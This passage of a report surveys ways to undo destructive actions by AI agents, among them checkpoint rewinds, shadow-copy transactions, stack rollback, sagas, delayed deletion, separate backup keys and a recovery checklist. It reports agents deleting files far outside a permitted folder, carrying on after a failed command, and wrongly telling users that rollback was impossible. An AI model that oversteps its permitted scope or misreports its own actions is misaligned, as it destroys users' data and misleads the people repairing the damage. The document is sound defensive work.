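| Start again with notes on earlier failures | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continue or return to a checkpoint | 87.8% | 51.2% |

The monitor's result with GPT-5.4 suggests that relying on prevention can have serious drawbacks, though some of its blocks may have been right. In one case, it stopped an agent from altering a reference file, which the task instructions prohibited.

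In one assignment, an agent had to catalogue a set of image files without changing six deliberately damaged ones that programmers used for testing. It ran the catalogue program with the wrong setting, and the program overwrote the damaged files with valid images. When the agent continued from there, it made six new damaged files, but their contents didn't match the originals. Starting again brought back the originals but lost the agent's finished repairs, and none of the 26 restarts met every requirement. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the program, which restored the original files and kept the repairs.

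GPT-5.4 did worse when its context was restored without the files than when it continued without going back, completing 43.9% of assignments instead of 62.2%. The restored context described the files as they had been, but the later changes were still on the disk. A user who rewinds a conversation with an agent should therefore check whether the files were restored too.

AgentRewind cannot undo network requests, calls to outside services or changes outside the workspace. Its snapshots also leave out some files in the workspace, including those that hold passwords. It makes separate copies of Git histories in subfolders, but not of one at the top level. The September 2026 script damaged a Git history, which AgentRewind could not have restored if it was at the top level.

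The agent also has to detect that something is wrong. In these tests the checker flagged the error, but an agent that registers its folder cleanup as a success has no reason to undo it.

Some coding tools have their own checkpoints, and what they can restore depends on how they detect changes. If a tool saves a file only when the agent changes it through the built-in editor, it will miss files the agent deletes with a shell command, an instruction typed directly to the operating system. It would also miss deletions by a script, which is how the September files disappeared. Users can test this by having the agent delete a throwaway file with a shell command and then trying to restore it.

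### Transactions on a shadow copy

A checkpoint helps after a bad change, while a transaction keeps a change from taking effect until it has passed a check. Databases have long used transactions for jobs such as bank transfers, where the system must both take money from one account and add it to another, or do neither. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to an agent's whole task.

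Cordon sits between the agent and its tools and works in three stages:

1. **Prepare.** The agent changes a shadow copy of the files, which it can read and edit as if it were the real one. Emails and other outgoing actions wait in an outbox.
2. **Validate.** Cordon checks the proposed changes and the waiting actions together, along with the earlier results that led to them.
3. **Commit or abort.** Cordon either applies the changes to the real files and releases the outgoing actions, or discards both.

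The combined check matters because steps that are harmless on their own can do harm together. For example, an agent may read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and post the summary in a company chat, which can leak the password.

Cordon's commit rule is

commit(T) ⇒ valid(T, C) ∧ staged(E) ∧ recoverable(W, D)

Cordon may commit a transaction only if the transaction satisfies the constraints, every outgoing action is still waiting, and Cordon can still restore the files it is about to change or delete. The constraints combine what the user currently wants, what the agent has authority to do and the system's policies.

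### A hypothetical replay of the September deletion

Nobody has run the September 2026 script through Cordon. The script ran on Windows, and the Cordon prototype works on macOS and Linux. But the reported figures are enough to work out what the commit rule would do if a Windows version of Cordon copied the developer's whole project and the links in the copy led to copied files instead of live ones.

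The user asks the agent to clean a test folder, F. The operator has set a policy that the agent may delete files only inside that folder, so a valid transaction has to meet this condition:

D ⊆ F

The agent's script runs on the shadow copy, follows the 614 links and deletes 55,550 copied files. Cordon compares the copy with the original and lists the proposed deletions:

55,550 deletions = 7,332 inside F + 48,218 outside F

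The 48,218 deletions outside the folder break the policy, so valid(T, C) is false and Cordon cannot commit. It discards the shadow copy, and the developer's files stay as they were.

This works only if Cordon determines where each file really is. A path such as `test/link/prices.csv` appears to be inside the test folder even if `link` leads somewhere else. If Cordon relied on the path as written, it would treat all 55,550 files as inside F and allow the deletions. The prototype converts paths to a standard form before using them, and for this policy the conversion would have to follow links.

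The policy also has to be specific enough. If it allowed the agent to delete anything in the project, the same 55,550 deletions would be valid. Chen and colleagues instead used a limit on the number of files in their test of mass deletion. A limit of 10,000 would have stopped the September script, but it would not protect a folder of twelve contracts. A limit of 5,000 would have blocked even the 7,332 deletions the agent was supposed to make.

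The real prototype would differ in some details. It lets commands write only to the temporary copy, so an attempt to delete live files elsewhere on the disk should fail. It also leaves Git's folder out of the copy to save time, which would shorten the list of deletions, but a single deletion outside F would still break the rule.

### Cordon's results and costs

Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 simulated tasks that involved risks such as leaked secrets and mass deletions. An unprotected agent caused the harm in all 45. Cordon stopped it in every task, while defences modelled on existing products and methods stopped it in 14, detected it too late in 5 and missed it in 26.

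These tasks target the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score may not carry over to unfamiliar errors. Every task also contained a violation, so the test could not reveal false alarms. On two sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it. They scored 90.0% with it and 87.5% without it on one set, and 100% in both cases on the other.

A separate test compared Cordon's rollback with Git commands that programmers often use to discard changes. In 15 trials, Cordon took a median of 4.17 milliseconds to roll back, and the task could continue every time. Git's "restore" and "reset" commands each left a median of 73 differences, and the task could never continue, partly because they ignore new files Git isn't tracking. Adding Git's "clean" command fixed 12 of the 15 trials. It failed in the other three, where the agent had changed file permissions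 that Git does not fully record.

With Cordon, the average risky task took 31.4 seconds instead of 25.6 when the user approved every action it held for review. When the user rejected those actions, the average fell to 23.6 seconds because many tasks ended early. The slowdown would probably be greater on large projects, since the prototype copies the working files before it runs a command.

Cordon can protect only against actions it can observe. An unsupported plug-in may change something without going through the shadow copy or the outbox.

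### Undoing recorded steps in reverse order

Some agents have to work on a live system, such as a cloud service that is already failing. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents that repair such services. STRATUS records the state of the service before a repair and adds each change to a stack, a list from which a program takes the newest entry first.

A repair plan can contain up to 20 commands. After running them, STRATUS measures how badly the service is doing:

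μ = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

A is the number of alerts, V the number of broken service guarantees and L the number of unhealthy machines. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each one counts. STRATUS keeps the repair if μ is no higher than before and the service hasn't crashed. Otherwise it undoes each change in the stack, most recent first.

In one of the paper's examples, a repair installs faulty software and raises μ from 15 to 24 and then to 30, so STRATUS returns the service to the state where μ was 15. In another, μ rises from 12 to 18 but then falls to 9, so STRATUS keeps the repair. A repair can therefore make things worse for a while, as restarting a machine often does.

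STRATUS allows only actions that have a matching undo. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. The component that undoes changes is called an agent, but it follows the stack mechanically.

With GPT-4o, STRATUS fixed 9 of 13 simulated failures, while the best rival system fixed 6. STRATUS fixed only 2 with a single attempt and 3 when it could retry without undoing the failed attempt, so most of the benefit came from combining retries with undo. The full system averaged 13.5 minutes and $0.88 per problem, compared with 73 seconds and $0.16 for a single attempt.

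STRATUS also fixed 9 of 18 problems in a second set of tests, but that result is weaker because in eight problems it relied on simulated faults disappearing after a restart, which real faults may not do. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems*, a 2026 research review, nevertheless recommends safety rules that make agents' actions reversible, and cites STRATUS as its evidence.

STRATUS could still fail to detect data loss. If an agent emptied a table of bookings, the machines might stay healthy and trigger no alert, so μ would not rise. The ban on actions without an undo should prevent this, but Chen, Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not detect every destructive action.

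### Sagas and compensating actions

An agent cannot return an airline's booking system to an earlier state, but it can cancel a booking. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed a way of organising such work, which they called a saga. A saga divides a long job into smaller transactions that take effect immediately, and pairs each transaction, T, with a compensating action, C. If the fourth transaction fails, the system compensates for the first three in reverse order:

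T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄ fails, C₃, C₂, C₁

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) adapts this to language models. In its main example, agents book a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel in Cologne and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel is full, the system can cancel the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight, in reverse order because later bookings depend on earlier ones. Cancelling may cost money, so the system also records which bookings depend on each other and replans only the affected part of the trip.

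Chang and Geng tested their approach on four planning problems, such as getting a family home for Thanksgiving dinner after a flight delay. Ordinary models made errors that a reliable record of past steps could help prevent. For instance, in a problem about wedding guests, DeepSeek R1 responded to a traffic alert by sending a driver to the airport, although he had already been there. But Chang and Geng give examples instead of success rates, and they did not test whether compensating actions work on real bookings.

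A compensating action can itself contain errors. Suppose a shop has ten chairs and a customer orders three, leaving seven. If the cancellation program always adds one chair back to the stock, however many were ordered, the shop's records will show eight chairs instead of ten. A programmer who tested the program only with single-chair orders would not notice the error.

*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) recommends property-based testing to check that an undo works. A test program generates many different orders, cancels each one and checks a property that should always hold, such as stock returning to its original level. This testing has to happen before an agent relies on the cancellation, because a faulty cancellation adds a second error to the first.

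### Keeping undo outside the agent's reach

Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes an agent trying to reverse its own mistake. A user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had worked and tried to move the files there one at a time, which destroyed them. When the user asked it to reverse the operation, it looked for the files in the missing folder and apologised repeatedly.

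The agent's record of its work was wrong, so reversing the recorded steps could not bring the files back. A snapshot taken before the first command would have worked, because a separate program could restore it without relying on the agent's record. Vanlightly therefore suggests that recovery should depend on outside systems and people, since the misunderstanding that causes an error can also spoil the repair.

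An agent can also destroy the means of undoing its actions, sometimes by accident, for instance by deleting a folder of old backups to free space. AgentRewind keeps its snapshots outside the workspace, but that may not be enough if the agent can run shell commands with the user's full permissions. The operating system also has to deny the agent access to the snapshots.

Letting an agent request a rollback of its own private files is usually safe. A person should approve any request to roll back shared data, because the rollback can erase other people's work. In both cases, the agent should not be able to delete saved copies, shorten how long a service keeps them, or turn off saving.

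### Delayed deletion at Railway

A program that checks an agent's commands helps only if the commands go through it. Delayed deletion, also called soft deletion, works even when an agent contacts the storage service directly, as the PocketOS agent did, because the service itself marks data as deleted but keeps it for a fixed period.

Before PocketOS lost its database, Railway already offered a 48-hour recovery window for volumes deleted in its dashboard, but not for those deleted through its API. Another customer had lost a volume to the same API command eleven days earlier, on 13 April 2026. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told that customer that the command deleted volumes immediately and permanently.

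Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, announced that deletions through the API would now have the same 48-hour delay, and gave the PocketOS case as the reason. Railway also delayed the deletion of a volume's backups. The company did not immediately redesign its access tokens. Abdelwahab wrote only that it would look again at how customers choose what a token can do.

When someone deletes a volume, Railway emails a restoration link to the workspace's administrators, according to a reply in *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected*. Nobody can work with the volume's files until an administrator uses the link. An agent with a stolen or misplaced token can still interrupt a business by deleting a volume, but the data survives.

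Customers cannot shorten the delay. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer who wanted a volume deleted immediately learned that Railway's staff could not speed up the process either. This is inconvenient, but it makes the delay a pre-committed undo, because an agent could use a "delete immediately" option if the API had one.

The delay can also be confusing. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, another customer, meirelon, saw deleted volumes still on the list, concluded that the deletions had failed and kept repeating them. An agent might make the same mistake and try a more drastic command. Clearly labeling deleted volumes with the time of final deletion would make this less likely.

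The forty-eight-hour delay may be too short for a small business. If an agent deletes a volume at six on a Friday evening, the data disappears at six on Sunday, before most people are back at work. The delay also applies only to whole volumes, so it would not help if an agent ran a database command that deleted every table.

### Backups under separate credentials

Backups cover many of these remaining cases, but only if the agent's key cannot delete them. The PocketOS token gave access to the whole account, so it might also have given access to backups the company kept there. Storing a copy in another region is not enough if it belongs to the same account, which is why UniSuper lost the copy in its second region along with its main one.

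A safer arrangement uses separate keys for separate jobs. The agent's key can change the live data but has no access to the backups. The backup program's key can read the live data and add new copies, but cannot change or delete old ones. A third key, which a person keeps away from the agent's computer, can delete old backups. If an agent finds the backup program's key in a stray file, as the PocketOS agent found its token, it still cannot erase the existing copies.

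Separate keys protect older copies from the agent, but not from a backup schedule that deletes them before anyone notices the damage.

### Costs and limits of undo

A company that deletes 200 GB of data a day and keeps it recoverable for 48 hours needs about 400 GB of extra storage. Extending the period to 30 days would give people much more time to notice an error, but would require about 6,000 GB. The company would also be keeping data it may have promised to erase, such as a former customer's records.

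Holding back outgoing actions can slow an agent down or stop it. Suppose an agent has to email a supplier and use the reply to update a price list. If the email waits in an outbox until the task is finished, the reply never comes. The operator has to split the task into two transactions, and once the first has sent the email, nobody can undo the sending.

Rolling back shared data can also erase later changes by other people or agents, as restoring a whole file did in Waghmare and Sufi's test. STRATUS avoids such conflicts between its own agents by letting only one make changes at a time. This is slow, and it doesn't stop a person from changing the service through another route.

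In *Agentic Transaction*, Sun, Wang and Li (2026) point out that agents often discover which files and services they need only as they work, so it isn't always possible to predict which tasks will conflict. They propose giving agents separate versions of a shared project and merging the results, as programmers do with code. The merge can still fail when two agents change the same thing.

None of these designs can recall a message that has left the system, and a rollback can make such a message wrong. If an agent raises a shop's prices and emails them to customers, restoring the old price list leaves the customers with the wrong prices, so somebody also has to send a correction.

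### The order of recovery

After a destructive action, the order of the repair matters because a hurried step can destroy evidence or the last good copy. A sensible order has six steps:

1. **Stop the agent.** End its session and any scripts it started, and suspend its keys. Closing the chat window may leave a script running. If the lost files were on a local disk, stop other programs from writing to that disk as well.
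2. **Preserve the logs.** Save the agent's full context, its commands and their results, and the platform's own records before any of them expire. If a delayed deletion is about to become final, cancel it first.
3. **Find the newest intact copy.** Check deleted items, snapshots and backups, and ask the provider whether it holds others. The newest copy may already contain the damage.
4. **Restore it separately.** Use a new folder or a spare database, so that the restoration doesn't overwrite anything that survived.
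5. **Verify the result.** Count the records, open some of them and compare them with an independent source, such as payment records. Then add any good work that people have done since the copy was made.
6. **Change the permissions.** Replace the agent's suspended keys with ones that allow only what its job requires.

A quick, factual report from the agent can speed up the first three steps. It might write, "At 14:02 I ran cleanup.py with the deployment key. It deleted files outside the test folder. I have stopped, and I have not tried to restore anything." The user then knows which script to look for, which key to suspend, and that the backup must be from before about 14:02. Finding this out without the report could take hours.

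Each statement still needs checking, because an error in the report can lead to the wrong repair. Suppose the agent reports that the deletion happened at 14:30, when it noticed the loss, but its script had started at 13:55. A user who relied on the report might restore a snapshot from 14:00, when many of the files were already gone. Checking the script's log would show the earlier start time and lead the user to the intact snapshot from 13:00.

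| Statement by the agent | What the user should check |
|---|---|
| "The deletion happened at 14:30." | The times in the script's log and the platform's records |
| "The script has stopped." | Running programs and recent requests made with the same key |
| "Only test files were affected." | The real locations of the deleted files, after following any links |
| "Rollback is impossible." | The platform's backups and deleted items, its documentation and its support staff |
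| "I have restored everything." | The number and contents of the files, compared with an intact copy |

An agent's claim that rollback is impossible deserves particular suspicion, since the Replit and PocketOS agents were both wrong about recovery. An agent may not have permission to see every backup, and some copies may be visible only to the provider's staff. A claim that rollback is possible also needs checking, because a backup can exist and still be empty.

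Permanent changes to permissions come last because the people restoring the data may need the existing permissions, and suspending the agent's keys already keeps it out. The logs also show which permissions the agent used. Before letting the agent back in, the user can create a disposable volume outside its permitted area and try to delete it with the new key. If the deletion succeeds, the key's permissions are still too broad.
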